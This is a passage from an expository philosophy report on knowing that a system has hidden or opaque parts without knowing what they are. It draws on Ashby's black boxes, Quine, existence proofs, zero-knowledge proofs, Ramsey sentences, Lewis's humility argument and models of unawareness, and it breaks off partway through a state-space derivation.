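# Knowing That a System Has Hidden Parts Without Knowing What They Are

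## Systems, parts and opacity

A person can know that something has a hidden part without knowing what the part is. A doctor may be sure that a patient has an infection without knowing which one, and an accountant may be able to show that money has left a firm without knowing where it went. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long dealt with this gap, and logicians, physicists, statisticians and theorists of automata (abstract machines that step from one state to the next) have each met their own form of it. It has recently become a practical problem in machine learning, where engineers can read every number inside a model and still not know what most of them do. A related problem is how anyone could know that a list of a thing's parts is complete.

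For example, a surveyor might measure the front of a house from outside and get 12 metres. Indoors, she measures every room and every wall along the same line, and the total is 10 metres. She can conclude that her indoor measurements leave out 2 metres of the house, but she hasn't seen that part and can't work out from the subtraction what it is.

She can have four grades of knowledge about the missing stretch. She already knows that it exists and how large it is in total, though not how many spaces it comprises, since one gap of 2 metres and two gaps of 1 metre leave the same remainder. If the study wall grows warm whenever somebody lights the kitchen range, she can guess that whatever is behind the plaster has the role of carrying smoke. If she breaks open the wall, she learns what is there, perhaps a brick chimney stack with a boarded-up cupboard beside it.

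The grades do not have to come in that order. Someone who knocks on a panel and hears a hollow sound learns that there is a space behind it, but not how wide it is. A neighbour who has only ever seen smoke leave the roof knows what a flue does without knowing any of its measurements. Progress in one grade also does not bring the next any closer. Measuring the 2 metres to the nearest millimetre would not show whether the space holds a chimney or a staircase.

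Even the claim that a hidden part exists rests on assumptions. The tape must be accurate, the two measurements must follow the same line, and the surveyor must not have skipped a room. If she forgot the pantry, the part she calls hidden is a room that everyone else in the house knows about.

### Systems and their parts

In this report, a *system* is whatever someone is studying, with a stated boundary between it and its surroundings. The house's boundary is the outer face of its walls, so a shed in the garden is not a missing part. The usual definitions are more about elements than boundaries. *System (glossary)*, an entry in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, gives three. The oldest is the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "set of elements in interaction". All three take the elements as given, which is a problem when the question is whether an element has gone unnoticed.

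The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gives the example of a pendulum 40 centimetres long in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and communication in machines and animals. An experimenter draws the pendulum 30° to one side, releases it and records its position every quarter-second: 30°, 10°, then −24° on the far side. To check whether 10° always leads to −24°, he releases the pendulum from 10°, and a quarter-second later it is at +3°. The same recorded state has led to two different states. Adding the mass of the bob to the record does not remove the discrepancy, but adding the angular velocity does, because the bob was moving when it passed through 10° in the first run and started from rest in the second.

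Ashby defined a system as "a list of variables" rather than an object, because any object has more variables than anyone studies. A pendulum, for example, also has a temperature, an electrical conductivity and a film of moisture with bacteria in it. The experimenter revises the list until each state has a single successor. If a state has more than one, he knows that the list lacks something, but not what. He can know this only because he requires single successors. Ashby allowed that he could instead settle for regular averages and look no further.

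*Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2016) uses "system" only for a piece of the world, never for a model of it. A scientist can stipulate a model, but can only observe a system or act on it. The definition above follows Fields on what a system is and Ashby on the need to say which one is meant.

A *part*, or component, is an item in a stated way of dividing up a system. A house can be divided by rooms into kitchen, study and hall, or by trades into brickwork, joinery, pipes and wiring. The wiring is not on the list of rooms, but that does not make the list incomplete. Ashby made the same point with a radio, which has one diagram of connections for an electrician and another for a mechanic. An insulator firmly joins two pieces in the mechanic's diagram but separates them in the electrician's. Fields holds that "component" becomes precise only when someone stipulates a model of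 the whole and then splits it into factors. In classical physics, that means writing the set of possible states of the whole as a product of the factors' sets of states. Quantum theory uses the tensor product instead.

Once the surveyor has decided to count rooms, whether her list includes them all is a fact about the house, not a matter of taste. But she cannot ask whether she has listed all the parts without specifying what counts as a part.

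Divisions also differ in their *level of description*, or how finely they separate a system into parts. A bridge-builder counts girders, though he knows they consist of atoms. In an artificial neural network, a researcher may count single numbers, neurons (small units that each combine many numbers into one), or the concepts that the network appears to use. The level can change the answer to a simple question. In Ashby's example, an exciseman who knows which buildings in his district are breweries will say that the English brewing industry is localised, while a map-maker who cannot single out any county as its seat will say it is not.

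A coarse description of a system can correctly predict every change it describes, which makes it hard to discover what it omits. Ashby describes a machine with five states, in which *a* goes to *e*, *c* goes to *a*, *d* goes to *b*, and *b* and *e* stay as they are. One observer cannot tell *a* from *d*, or *b* from *e*, so he sees only three states: K (*a* or *d*), L (*c*) and M (*b* or *e*). His predictions never fail, because K always goes to M, L always goes to K, and M stays put. Another observer can distinguish only two states, P (*a*, *b* or *c*) and Q (*d* or *e*). He finds that the machine only sometimes moves from P to Q, so he starts looking for better instruments.

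The unlucky observer has learned from his failures that his description groups together states that behave differently. The other observer's description misses two distinctions, but he cannot discover this from any record he can make at his own level.

The *content* of a part is what it is or does. Of the surveyor's four grades, content includes role and identity but not existence or size. An *opaque part* is one whose content a given observer does not know and cannot readily find out. Opacity depends on the observer, since the mason who built the chimney would find nothing opaque about it.

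### The black box

A system is a *black box* to an observer who can study it only through its inputs and outputs. Ashby devoted a chapter to the idea. In one of his examples, a secret, sealed bomb-sight had gone wrong, and someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair. The idea was still changing at the time. *Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) traces it through the writings of the cyberneticians, from an unnamed scheme of inputs and outputs to digital representations of the human brain.

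Ashby imagined a box that has fallen from a flying saucer, so that the experimenter has no prior knowledge of it. The experimenter keeps a log, which Ashby calls a protocol. At 11.18 he does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles a second. At 11.19 he pushes a switch marked K and the note rises to 480. At 11.20 he accidentally hits a button and the box gets 20°C hotter. With a long enough protocol he can tabulate what follows what, and if each combination of input and state has a single successor, the table fully describes the behaviour he has seen. He can learn only what he can get by rearranging the protocol, "all that, and nothing more", in Ashby's words. Fields defines a black box as a system about which no observer can have more information, guesses aside, than a finite list of finite bit strings contains.

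So what does the log leave open? Ashby compares two devices. In one, an axle turns a heavy wheel through a spring while the wheel drags in a trough of liquid. The other is an electrical circuit with an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. With suitable settings both obey the same equation,

*a* z″ + *b* z′ + *c* z = *w*,

where *w* is the input, z is the output, z′ is the rate at which z changes and z″ is the rate at which z′ changes. Start both from rest, cover the middle of each, and no sequence of inputs, however long, will separate them. The observer can know the behaviour exactly and have no idea whether the box holds a wheel or a coil. The number of parts stays open too. Ashby cites the mathematician Claude Shannon for the result that indefinitely many networks of relays produce any given behaviour, and in the same year the mathematician Edward Moore proved a theorem about how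 far experiments can identify a machine with finitely many states.

Ashby doubted that opening a black box makes it fully transparent, and he gave the example of a bicycle. Every link between pedal and wheel seems visible, but the last links are the forces that hold the metal's atoms together, which the rider cannot see. He even said that all real objects are black boxes. Fields uses the example of a laptop. Opening the case reveals more sealed components, each with its own interior, and at some point the observer stops asking what is inside. *Darkening the Black Box* (Glanville, 2017) goes further, arguing that any black box may consist of more black boxes, and that even one that behaves consistently has not become transparent, since past consistency does not guarantee future consistency.

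*Glanville's 'Black Box'*, a paper on Glanville's work, distinguishes trivial machines, which an observer can come to understand completely from their inputs and outputs, from non-trivial machines, which an observer can never completely understand this way. A non-trivial machine can consist of trivial machines joined together, so a box that looks opaque from outside may have transparent parts inside.

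Although a system's parts can have hidden parts of their own, someone who opens a laptop still learns that it contains a battery, a fan and a circuit board. The remaining unknowns are at a finer level of description, which does not matter for many purposes, such as replacing the fan.

### Why a part may be opaque

Some parts are opaque because they are sealed off, though the observer would understand them if he could get at them. Ashby's example is a calculator with a magnetic tape, which prints 1 or 2 according to how an operator set a switch ten minutes earlier. An observer who can see the tape predicts the output from its present magnetisation, while one who cannot see it has to refer to the earlier switch setting and will insist that the machine has a memory. Ashby thought the two were describing different systems, one with the tape and one without, and that to speak of memory is to admit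 that part of the system is hidden. Parts are often sealed off deliberately. Programmers know what is inside a module but hide it from users, who don't need to know, so that they can change it without disturbing them. IEEE's *Closed box* accordingly describes the closed-box view as a deliberate abstraction rather than an admission of ignorance.

Other parts are open to inspection but too complex to follow. Newton's theory in principle determines how any number of bodies move under gravity, but Ashby pointed out that applying it to even half a dozen is far too much work, and astrophysicists want to know about clusters of 20,000 stars. A complete answer would fill volumes with numerical tables, so Ashby advised asking a smaller question, such as whether the cluster will contract to a ball or spread into a disc. Much of the philosophical writing on opacity in computing is about this kind of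 complexity.

A part can also be opaque because the observer has no concept for it. Ashby mentions the biochemist Frederick Gowland Hopkins's work on vitamins and notes that, until researchers identified them, rats on what counted as the same diet did not reliably respond in the same way. A chemist of the period who sorted food into protein, fat, carbohydrate, salts and water could see one rat thrive and another sicken, and infer that he had missed some difference. But he could not ask how much vitamin each rat had eaten. He was free to analyse the food, but further analysis using the same five categories would not have helped.

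The difference matters because each obstacle needs a different remedy. An investigator can unlock a sealed part or ask its builder about it. A complex part requires more computing power or a more modest question. None of these remedies supplies a missing concept. One part can also present all three obstacles in turn. For example, an engineer might force open a casing, find a mechanism too intricate to trace, and discover after a year's work that it does something he has no word for.

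### Three questions, and the house again

This raises three questions. Can anyone know that a part exists without knowing its content? The surveyor seems to show that they can, though she does know that her 2 metres lie inside a house, between walls, and take up room. If such knowledge is possible, how much can a person learn from it about, say, the number of hidden parts or the harm they could do? And can anyone establish a *completeness claim*, the claim that a list includes every part of a system at a stated level of description?

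The house example partly answers the last question. Suppose the surveyor visits a second house, where the outside measures 12 metres and the rooms and walls also add up to 12. She took one measurement outside and nine inside, of four rooms and five walls, and each may be wrong by as much as a centimetre. If all the errors add up, the house could have up to 10 centimetres of hidden space. She can rule out a secret room 2 metres wide, but not a 5-centimetre cavity behind the panelling, which is wide enough for a bundle of letters.

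She can shrink that margin by making assumptions about her errors. If they are independent, as likely to be too high as too low, and typically about half a centimetre, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the remainder is half a centimetre times the square root of ten, or about 1.6 centimetres. A 5-centimetre cavity then looks unlikely. But she cannot tell from the sum of the measurements whether the errors are independent. If she rounds each of the nine indoor measurements up to the next whole centimetre, she adds half a centimetre to each on average, or 4.5 centimetres in total, which is enough to hide a cavity of that width.

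The same tape is much more useful in the first house. She has 2 metres left over and at most 10 centimetres of error, so at least 1.9 metres of that building are missing from her list, whatever they turn out to be. In the second house, a finer tape would lower the limit on what she could have missed, but not to zero. It also wouldn't reveal a gas pipe inside one of the walls, because she has already counted that space as wall.

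## Knowing that a part exists without knowing what it is

The sentence "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean that Ralph thinks there are spies, as most people do, or that he thinks a particular person is a spy. The philosopher W. V. Quine called the difference vast in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). He found the same ambiguity in "I want a sloop", which can mean that the speaker wants a particular boat, or that any sloop will do because he wants only "relief from slooplessness".

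The contrast carries over from belief to knowledge. Take the accountant who can show that money has left a firm, and suppose she can also show that somebody inside stole it. Let K stand for "she knows that", ∃x for "there is some x such that", and Fx for "x is a thief". Then there are two things she might have achieved:

K∃x Fx: she knows that there is a thief.

∃x K Fx: there is someone whom she knows to be a thief.

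An *existence claim* is a claim that a system has at least one part of some kind. Here, the claim is that the firm has at least one thief. A *witness* is a particular thing that makes an existence claim true. The accountant knows an existence claim in the first line and knows of a witness in the second.

She can infer the first line from the second, because if she knows that Baker is a thief, she can conclude that there is one. The reverse inference fails. Suppose only Adams and Baker had keys to the safe, and her evidence fits three situations: Adams took the money, Baker took it, or they took it together. There is a thief in all three, so she knows that there is a thief. But Adams is innocent in one of them and Baker in another, so there is nobody she knows to be a thief. She cannot rule out any of the three situations by reasoning from the evidence she has, so she would need new evidence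 to do it.

Quine used a story to illustrate a complication with the second formula. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and thinks he is a spy. Ralph has also once seen a grey-haired man at the beach, whom he takes for a pillar of the community and certainly not a spy. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy depends on how one describes Ortcutt, so Quine thought that a formula like the second makes no sense as it stands. He proposed instead a relation between Ralph, the man, and the property of being a spy. On this reading, Ralph believes both spyhood and non-spyhood of Ortcutt without contradicting himself. The formula ∃x K Fx is best read in the same way, as a relation between the knower, a thing, and a property.

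Even on this reading, knowing that a part exists falls short of knowing what it is. Once the surveyor has found the hollow spot in the study wall, she knows of a particular hidden space. She may have looked up at the chimney pot every morning without realising that it stands at the top of that space. In a sense she has a witness, a specific example of a hidden part, but she could not say what it is.

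Not every description of a hidden part is enough for a belief about that part in particular. Quine thought that one could in general pass from "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy" to "Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy". If that step were allowed for every description, it would abolish the distinction he had just drawn between believing that there are spies and believing of someone in particular that he is a spy. Anyone who thinks that there are spies, and that no two are exactly the same height, can conclude that the shortest spy is a spy. It would follow that there is someone he believes to be a spy, even if he suspects no one. The surveyor could likewise coin the phrase "the largest hidden space in this house" and claim to have found that space. The obvious descriptions to rule out are those that only repeat the claim that the thing exists. It is harder to settle whether descriptions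 of a thing's role should be ruled out too.

### Proofs that leave the example open

In mathematics, a person can be completely certain that something exists without being able to identify an example of it. For example, Harvey Mudd College's *Rational Irrational Power* gives a short proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. An irrational number is one that is not a ratio of whole numbers. The proof starts from the fact that √2 is irrational and considers the number √2^√2.

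If √2^√2 is rational, the search is over, since both the base and the power are √2. If it is irrational, use it as the new base and raise it to the power √2:

(√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2,

which is rational. So there is a suitable pair of numbers in either case.

Someone who has followed every line of the proof still cannot name a pair that works. She knows only that exactly one of (√2, √2) and (√2^√2, √2) does. Other existence proofs leave many more candidates. In a firm of 367 people, at least two must share a birthday because there are only 366 possible dates, but any of the 67,161 pairs of colleagues could share one.

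A much harder theorem shows that √2^√2 is irrational. Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider proved in 1934 that if A and B are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, A is neither 0 nor 1, and B is irrational, then A^B is irrational. Since √2 is irrational and is a root of x² − 2, the theorem applies to √2^√2, and the second pair is the witness. An easier witness is the pair √2 and log₂ 9. √2 raised to the power log₂ 9 is 3, and log₂ 9 is irrational, because if it were a ratio p/q of whole numbers, then 2^p would equal 9^q, and an even number would equal an odd one. Both arguments find a witness without using the short proof.

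Intuitionists, mathematicians who hold that proving something exists requires being able to construct it, do not accept the short proof. They object to the step "either √2^√2 is rational or it is irrational", which relies on the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. An intuitionist will assert "A or B" only if he has a way to find out which. This objection invalidates only the short proof, not the theorem itself as ProofWiki's *Existence of Rational Powers of Irrational Numbers/Proof 2* claims, since anyone can check the pair √2 and log₂ 9 by calculation. Intuitionists may also be able to accept the harder proof, which uses the Gelfond-Schneider theorem. Urquhart (2005), in *Is Gelfond-Schneider constructive?*, thought the reasoning in a textbook version of Gelfond's proof appeared constructive, though he had not examined it in detail.

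In *Intuitionists and excluded-middle*, a contribution to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, a defender of classical logic answers the usual complaint that a proof without a witness is useless. He replies that knowledge can be useless and still be justified and true, and that such a proof is in fact useful for refuting universal hypotheses. For example, the short proof refutes the conjecture that every irrational number stays irrational when raised to the power √2.

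An intuitionist can agree that the conjecture is wrong. If it were true, √2^√2 would be irrational, because √2 is. By the conjecture again, (√2^√2)^√2 would also be irrational, but it equals 2. This argument does not assume that √2^√2 is either rational or irrational, so it does not need excluded middle. The two sides disagree only about the next step. A classical mathematician infers from "not every irrational number obeys the rule" that "some irrational number breaks it", but an intuitionist does not accept this until someone produces the number.

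The surveyor's reasoning has the same form. She shows that the listed rooms do not fill the house and concludes that it has an unlisted part. Intuitionists would accept her conclusion, because they accept excluded middle wherever a finite search would decide the question, and a house can be searched in finitely many steps. The objection therefore matters little for houses and most machines, but it does matter for infinite collections, which no one can finish searching.

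### Zero-knowledge proofs

A witness can also be hidden deliberately, unlike in the case of √2^√2. One person may have a witness and want to convince another that it exists without revealing it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *zero-knowledge proofs*, which do this, and Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991) showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that such proofs are possible for a very large class of claims.

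Their main example is about colouring a diagram. The diagram consists of dots, some of which are joined by lines. A proper three-colouring gives each dot one of three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Some diagrams have a proper three-colouring and some do not, and for a large diagram it can be extremely hard to find out. A prover has found one. A verifier has the same diagram and does not believe her. They proceed as follows:

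1. The prover randomly swaps the three colours around, so that all the red dots might become blue, all the blue ones green, and so on. She puts each dot's colour in a locked box with the dot's number on it, gives the verifier the boxes and keeps the keys.
2. The verifier picks one line at random.
3. The prover gives him the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that line.
4. He opens them. If he finds two different colours, they start again with a fresh swap and fresh boxes. If not, he rejects her claim.

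The boxes commit the prover to her colours before she knows which line he will pick. If the diagram has no proper colouring, then however she fills the boxes there will be at least one line with something wrong at its ends. In a diagram with 10 lines, the verifier picks a bad line with a probability of at least 1/10, so a cheat survives each round with a probability of at most 0.9. Goldreich and his colleagues prescribe as many rounds as the square of the number of lines, which makes 100 here. The cheat's chance of surviving them all is at most 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. (That is not the probability that no colouring exists, which also depends on how likely the verifier thought it beforehand that she was bluffing.)

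The verifier has not learned how the dots are coloured. In each round he has seen two different colours, and the random swap made all six ordered pairs equally likely. He can't combine the rounds, because red on dot 4 in one round may stand for a different original colour than red on dot 4 in the next. Without the swaps, he could get the whole colouring by asking about each line once.

Goldreich and colleagues made "learned nothing" precise. A proof is zero-knowledge if the session does not let the verifier compute anything in a reasonable time that he could not also have computed in a reasonable time had he simply believed the claim. This is true if he could have faked the session by himself. To do so, he guesses which line he will pick, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends and leaves the rest empty. Then he picks a line at random. He keeps the round if he guessed right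 and throws it away otherwise. After about 1,000 attempts he will have a record of 100 rounds that looks just like a real one. Since he can make such a record without knowing any colouring, he cannot extract the prover's colouring from the real one. The full definition is stricter, because it also covers verifiers who break the rules to try to learn more.

The verifier's record therefore will not convince anyone else, since a colleague who reads it cannot tell whether there was ever a prover. The verifier himself is convinced because he remembers that the prover locked the boxes before he picked the line.

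Locked boxes are impractical for most purposes, so in the digital version the prover encrypts the colours instead. Assuming that secure encryption exists, Goldreich and his colleagues proved that the method works for every claim in the class NP, which consists of claims that someone could check quickly if given the witness. The prover can convert any such claim into one about colouring a diagram. For instance, a prover can show that some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The verifier doesn't learn the assignment, or even whether any assignment that makes the formula true gives the first and third variables the same value.

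The verifier does have the diagram, though, so he knows exactly what kind of thing a proper colouring would be. He also knows that there are at least six, because swapping the colours in one produces five others. The method protects a witness only if the verifier could not have found it himself, and with 10 lines he could. If the diagram is in one piece, it has at most 11 dots, and a laptop can quickly try all 3^11, or 177,147, ways to colour them.

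### What a role adds

People who suspect a hidden part usually have more evidence than the verifier, because they have noticed something the part does. They know its role, which is one of the surveyor's four grades of knowledge. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey devised a way to write down such knowledge without claiming to know more.

Suppose a village doctor, long before anyone has seen a bacterium, has a theory about a well. Everyone who drinks from it catches a contagion, and everyone with the contagion has a fever within three days. He can see who drinks and who has a fever, but he has no idea what the contagion is. To form the *Ramsey sentence* of his theory, he takes out the word "contagion" and puts a variable in its place:

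There is some condition X such that everyone who drinks from the well gets X, and everyone who has X gets a fever within three days.

In symbols, with D for "drinks from the well" and V for "has a fever within three days", this is ∃X ∀p [(Dp → Xp) ∧ (Xp → Vp)]. The formula states that some property exists and specifies only its role. It has the same logical consequences about drinking and fever as the original theory. Schwarz (2015), in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, reports that the philosopher David Lewis gave a proof that this holds for such theories in general. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a theory's Ramsey sentence captures everything the theory claims about the world, as opposed to what it stipulates about the use of words.

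If any condition at all may serve as X, the doctor has only restated his observations and has learned nothing about a hidden cause. For example, X could be the condition of having drunk from the well. Everyone who drinks from the well then has X, and if all the drinkers fall ill, everyone who has X gets a fever. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true whenever all the drinkers fall ill, even if there is no contagion in anybody's body.

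### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general form of this difficulty against Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that we can learn from physics only the structure of the external world, meaning the pattern in which its unobserved contents are related, and nothing about the contents or the relations themselves.

Suppose a physicist says that there are four unobservable things and that some relation links them in a ring, but doesn't say what the relation is. If we call them *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the pairs *ab*, *bc*, *cd* and *da* link them in a ring, and in logic a set of ordered pairs like this counts as a relation. We could do the same with any four things, such as four planets. Any four things give 65,536 different sets of ordered pairs, and one of these will fit whatever pattern the physicist describes. He has therefore told us only that there are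 at least four things. Newman concluded that if we know only structure, we know nothing about the external world except how many things it contains.

Russell answered in a letter of 24 April 1928, which readers have generally taken as a surrender. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the letter's text is missing a crucial "not", so how much Russell conceded is disputed.

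One reply is that nobody's knowledge is so purely structural. The words "drinks" and "fever" stay in the doctor's Ramsey sentence, and he would have to withdraw it if the drinkers stayed healthy. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, complains that Newman's charge ignores the central role of observation in science. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we replace every non-logical word in a theory with a variable, and Newman is right that we then know only how many objects there are. On the second, we know the actual pattern of relations among the objects but not which objects they are, and so we still know a great deal.

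Keeping the observational words stops the theory from being trivial, but it adds little about the hidden part. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013) gives the general result. A theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has an empirically correct model with the right number of unobservable things in it. A model is a collection of things and relations that makes the theory true. So the sentence again adds only the number of unobservable things to the observations. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, however, Votsis (2003) argues that Newman never established that structural claims are uninformative, and that they may be the most we can hope for.

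The other reply is to restrict what may serve as X. Suppose the doctor insists that X must be a real bodily condition, not just any way of marking off a group of villagers. Then having drunk from the well no longer qualifies. *Humility and Constraints on O-Language* (Leuenberger 2010) describes a proposal of this kind by Lewis, on which only relatively natural, non-disjunctive properties are eligible. This restriction gives the doctor's sentence real content, because the sentence could now be false even if every drinker fell ill. For example, half of them might be reacting to lead and the other half to a parasite. The only internal condition they share would then be "poisoned or infested", which doesn't count because it is disjunctive.

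This reply seems the better of the two for anyone interested in hidden parts, since it at least concerns one. But the doctor's list of drinkers and fevers does not show which conditions are natural. He has to add the restriction to natural conditions himself, much as Ashby's experimenter insisted that each state have a single successor. He may have good reasons for it, if theories that posit natural conditions have worked well for other diseases. Someone who does not share the restriction can still accept all his records and deny that he has found anything inside the patients.

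### Ramseyan humility

Restricting X does not guarantee that only one thing could fill the role. In "Ramseyan Humility", Lewis argued that we can never know which properties fill the most basic roles in nature. He was concerned with *fundamental* properties, the simple ones on which everything else depends, and he thought that mass and charge might be among them. The argument, with the steps put in order, is roughly this:

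1. There is a true and complete final theory of physics, which covers every fundamental property at work in the world.
2. We know these properties only through what the theory tells us they do. "Mass" means whatever plays a certain role. The rest of our language contains no direct names for fundamental properties, though it is rich enough to express any possible observation.
3. The evidence for the theory is its record of successful predictions, and its Ramsey sentence yields the same predictions. So whatever supports the theory supports the Ramsey sentence equally.
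4. What a fundamental property does is not essential to it. Mass and charge could have exchanged roles, so there is a possible world just like ours in which they have. Philosophers call the view behind this step *quidditism*.
5. The Ramsey sentence is true in both worlds, so no observation could tell us which one we live in.

In the exchanged world, apples fall and balloons stick to jumpers exactly as they do here. Its physicists write the same equations and, like ours, use the word "mass" for whatever plays the mass role. Lewis gave a second version of the argument in which a property not found in our world, which his commentators call schmass, plays the mass role instead of mass.

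Lewis's first premise is that scientists have a complete list of fundamental properties. On his account, they could list every property and still not know what any of them is apart from what it does. Whittle (2006), in *On an Argument for Humility*, points out that the premise could be false. If everything consists of simpler things without end, there is no final list of fundamental properties, and Lewis's argument fails. But we would not know all the properties in that case either.

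The third premise has attracted more criticism. Schwarz objects that two sentences can have the same logical consequences in a given vocabulary without being equally good predictions. "I have a hand" and "I have something" logically entail the same sentences that don't contain the word "hand", but only the first implies that the speaker has a limb. He also objects that an observation can support a theory without following from it, if the theory makes the observation more probable. Schwarz found no reading of the argument that fits Lewis's wording and avoids serious mistakes. He is less critical of a simpler argument, that if we know mass only as the occupant of a role, an experiment can show only that the role is occupied.

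Leuenberger attacks an assumption that Lewis needs in addition to the second premise, namely that the non-theoretical part of our language cannot express any difference between worlds with the same structure. Lewis never explained why this should be so, and he put few restrictions on that language, which he allowed to include metaphysical vocabulary. Schwarz gives an example. Perhaps nothing counts as water unless it contains hydrogen, as hydrogen unless it contains a proton, or as a proton unless it has mass. Then a world where schmass has replaced mass contains no water, and someone who knows that her glass contains water knows that she is not in that world. Lewis's best answer is that we know water, too, only as whatever plays the water role. Schwarz finds that plausible, and if it is right, it answers the water example, but Lewis would have to say the same of every other ordinary word.

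Whittle accepts Lewis's framework for the sake of argument but denies that his conclusion is as bad as it sounds. If exactly one property plays the mass role in the actual world, then "the property that plays the mass role" picks it out, and we can say which property it is. Lewis also required us to distinguish the property from every merely possible occupant of the role. Whittle gives the example of a historian who knows everything there is to know about Napoleon. On some views of identity, another man leads exactly Napoleon's life in some possible world. Nothing the historian knows distinguishes the two men, so by Lewis's standard he cannot identify Napoleon, which is absurd. *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* replies on Lewis's behalf that his standard captures at least one legitimate sense of "identify".

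This is much the same dispute as the one about the shortest spy. Whittle counts being able to describe a thing's role as knowing what the thing is, and Lewis does not. Whittle's case is stronger than that of the man with no suspect, because a description of the mass role contains much more than the claim that something plays it. Physicists can use that description to predict where a planet will be next year, whereas "the shortest spy" would not help anyone catch a spy.

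Another reply is that Lewis has only rediscovered ordinary scepticism. Schaffer (2005), in *Quiddistic Knowledge*, compares Lewis's argument about properties with a sceptical argument about the external world. In some possible worlds, I am a brain in a vat and everything appears to me just as it does now. I cannot tell such a world from the actual one, and if that is enough to deprive me of knowledge, I do not know what is real. Lewis's argument has the same form, but it uses worlds in which properties have been exchanged instead of worlds in which I am a brain in a vat.

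Schaffer argues that whatever lets us know that we have hands should also let us know which properties there are. Some philosophers think we may ignore far-fetched alternatives, and an exchange of mass and charge is as far-fetched as our being brains in vats. Others think we may infer the best explanation of what we observe, and they can dismiss the exchange as a worse explanation. Those who hold that we perceive the world directly can say that we perceive charge when we put a finger in an electric socket. A sceptic who thinks we know nothing about the external world gives up no further knowledge by agreeing with Lewis. Schaffer adds that declaring the exchange impossible would not help, because the sceptic needs only that, for all we can prove, charge might obey some quite different law and all our measurements so far might have misled us.

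The parallel is not perfect. In *Quiddistic Knowledge, Quiddistic Belief*, Schwarz points out that a sceptic about the external world attacks beliefs people have, such as Schwarz's own belief that certain neurons respond to horizontal lines. If quidditism is true, we have no beliefs about the intrinsic natures of fundamental properties for the sceptic to attack. No physicist has an opinion on whether mass or schmass makes apples fall. If that is right, a theory on which well-founded beliefs count as knowledge has no beliefs to apply to here. Schaffer's reply then shows that the exchanged world is no special threat to what we believe about mass, but it doesn't give us knowledge of what mass is in itself.

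The issue does not arise for most hidden parts. Lewis did think that ignorance of fundamental properties spreads to nearly all the others, since they depend on the fundamental ones, but Whittle notes that this further step is controversial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* describes those who accept such ignorance as confining it to a particular class of properties. The village doctor's successors put water from the well under a microscope and found a bacterium, which they could then measure, grow in a dish and kill with heat. They had answered the doctor's question and could now treat the well, even if a follower of Lewis could insist that they had only learned more about what the bacterium does.

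Whittle's answer to Lewis, however, assumes as he did that exactly one property plays each role, though she remarks that it is unclear what entitled him to assume this. The assumption matters a good deal for ordinary parts. The surveyor's phrase "whatever carries the smoke behind the study wall" picks out one thing only if there is one flue. If there are two, she is still right that something carries the smoke, but her phrase fits both flues and she has identified neither. To know a part by its role, she must also know that nothing else in the house has that role, which requires a completeness claim.

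## Knowing that there are things one has never thought of

When the surveyor says that only one flue in the house carries smoke, she has considered the possibilities she could think of. She is uncertain about a second flue if she wondered whether the old bread oven has its own and couldn't decide, and unaware of it if the possibility never occurred to her.

*Unawareness* means not having a thing or a proposition in mind at all. In *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, Holliday (2024) describes an uncertain person as someone who can conceive of an event but does not know whether it obtains. Unawareness also differs from being sure that something is false. If the surveyor gives a tunnel under the cellar a probability of zero, she has thought about tunnels, whereas someone who has never thought about them has no opinion on whether there is one. In Holliday's model, a person is therefore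 aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its opposite.

The economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS. They mean that the possibility of such a disease had not occurred to her. This is different from being asked what AIDS was and having no answer, because then she would have known that she did not know.

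Sometimes a question is enough to end unawareness. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory has not noticed that a dog did nothing in the night, but he understands Holmes as soon as Holmes mentions it. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, use the story to separate failing to attend to something from lacking the concepts to conceive of it. They add a third condition, being unable to process a sentence, perhaps because it is too long. A reminder like Gregory's would have helped little with Ashby's chemist, who sorted all food into five categories and had no concept of a vitamin.

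### A proof that leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually represent knowledge with a *state space*. The analyst lists all the states the world might be in and treats an event as a set of states. For example, "it is raining" is the set of states in which it rains. In each state, a person considers certain states possible, and she knows an event if it holds in all of them. Ω is the set of all states, K(E) is the set of states in which she knows the event E, U(E) is the set of states in which she is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not".

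Dekel and his colleagues describe a man who is having a house built and has not foreseen that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. Let E be the event that the regulations forbid it. They propose three conditions on his unawareness:

- *Plausibility*: if he is unaware of E, he does not know E, and he does not know that he does not know it.
- *KU introspection*: he never knows, of a specific event, that he is unaware of it. In symbols, K(U(E)) is empty.
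- *AU introspection*: if he is unaware of E, he is also unaware of being unaware of E.

All three seem reasonable. The usual models add *Necessitation*, which means that he knows whatever holds in every state, or K(Ω) = Ω. The four together lead to trouble:

1. Suppose that in some state the man is unaware of E.
2. By AU introspection, he is also unaware of U(E), the event of his being unaware of the regulations.
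3. Plausibility applies to U(E) as it does to any event, so he does not know that he does not know U(E).
4. By KU introspection, he does not know U(E) in any state. So "he does not know U(E)" holds in every state.
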